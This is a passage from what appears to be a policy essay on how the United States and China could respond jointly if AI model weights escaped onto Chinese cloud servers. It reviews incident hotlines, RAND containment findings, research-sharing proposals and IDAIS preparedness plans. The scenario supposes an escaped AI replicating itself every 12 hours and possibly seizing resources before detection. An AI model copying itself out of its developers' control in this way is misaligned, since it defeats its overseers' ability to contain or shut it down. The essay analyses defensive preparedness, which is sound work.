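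The strongest reason for the origin state not to ask for help may be that the rival would learn from a list of infected servers exactly where to find the weights. Washington might prefer to approach the Chinese cloud company quietly, or hope that nobody in China looked closely at those 40 machines. That would be risky, because Chinese analysts might find the copies anyway and would then have good reason to wonder why nobody had told them.

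### Proposals for a joint response

Most published proposals concern what governments should do before an accident. They would help with the data-centre request to very different degrees.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh wrote after the Beijing summit of May 2026, proposes a voluntary line for exchanging technical facts about accidents, thefts by criminals and similar shared dangers. The State Department could run the American end with support from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. Both sides would use the line regularly in calm times so that it would work in an emergency.

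Elmgren and Koh are right to worry about speed. The existing telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If 200 escaped copies doubled every 12 hours, there would be 3,200 before the call took place. Elmgren and Koh also note that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided.

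Their proposed line would work well for sending the list of 40 servers. But they want to keep attribution and intelligence out of it, and Beijing's doubts about the request would mostly concern motive. Excluding those subjects makes it easier to place a first call but harder to use a second to discuss whether the first should be believed. It is also unclear who could commit either government to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in overseeing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or negotiating with China. Responsibilities are divided in China as well.

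Somani and colleagues at RAND, who studied emergencies from the developer's side, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment could also fail if the AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and to practise their procedures for raising the alarm. These preparations might save hours at the American laboratory in the data-centre case. They also sensibly call for better international coordination, but they don't say what a Chinese official should do on receiving a request.

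Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share without harming themselves. They assess four areas of research for four risks: advancing dangerous AI in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing other national secrets, and giving the rival an opening for sabotage. They judge joint work on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be fairly safe because it mostly involves writing down what both sides already know. They reach the same conclusion about research on verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or the hardware it runs on. Sharing infrastructure or methods for testing models is riskier.

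Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent for sharing safety technology from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A standard way of fingerprinting model weights might be similarly safe to share. Verification also carries risks, because an inspector in a data centre could learn about its security, and a rival that helped design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find the flaws.

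Research of this kind takes years, so starting it during an accident would be useless. Protocols are safe to share because they keep rivals away from real systems, but in an emergency somebody eventually has to examine the server with the escaped model on it. That is closer to joint testing, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. The rivals could still agree in advance on the format of a request, the evidence it must contain and how technicians should isolate a machine.

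The broadest plan comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for emergency preparedness agreements between states. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks each country's AI safety authority to help write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together, according to the text reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks (2024)*, adds that the agreements would cover registering models and disclosing information about them.

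An international body that had to call a meeting would be too slow to respond to agents whose numbers double every 12 hours. Laboratories could save time by registering the hash of each new model in advance. Beijing could then compare a file on a Chinese server with a record that Washington could not have fabricated after the incident began. Beijing would still have to decide whether the copy had escaped or someone had put it there.
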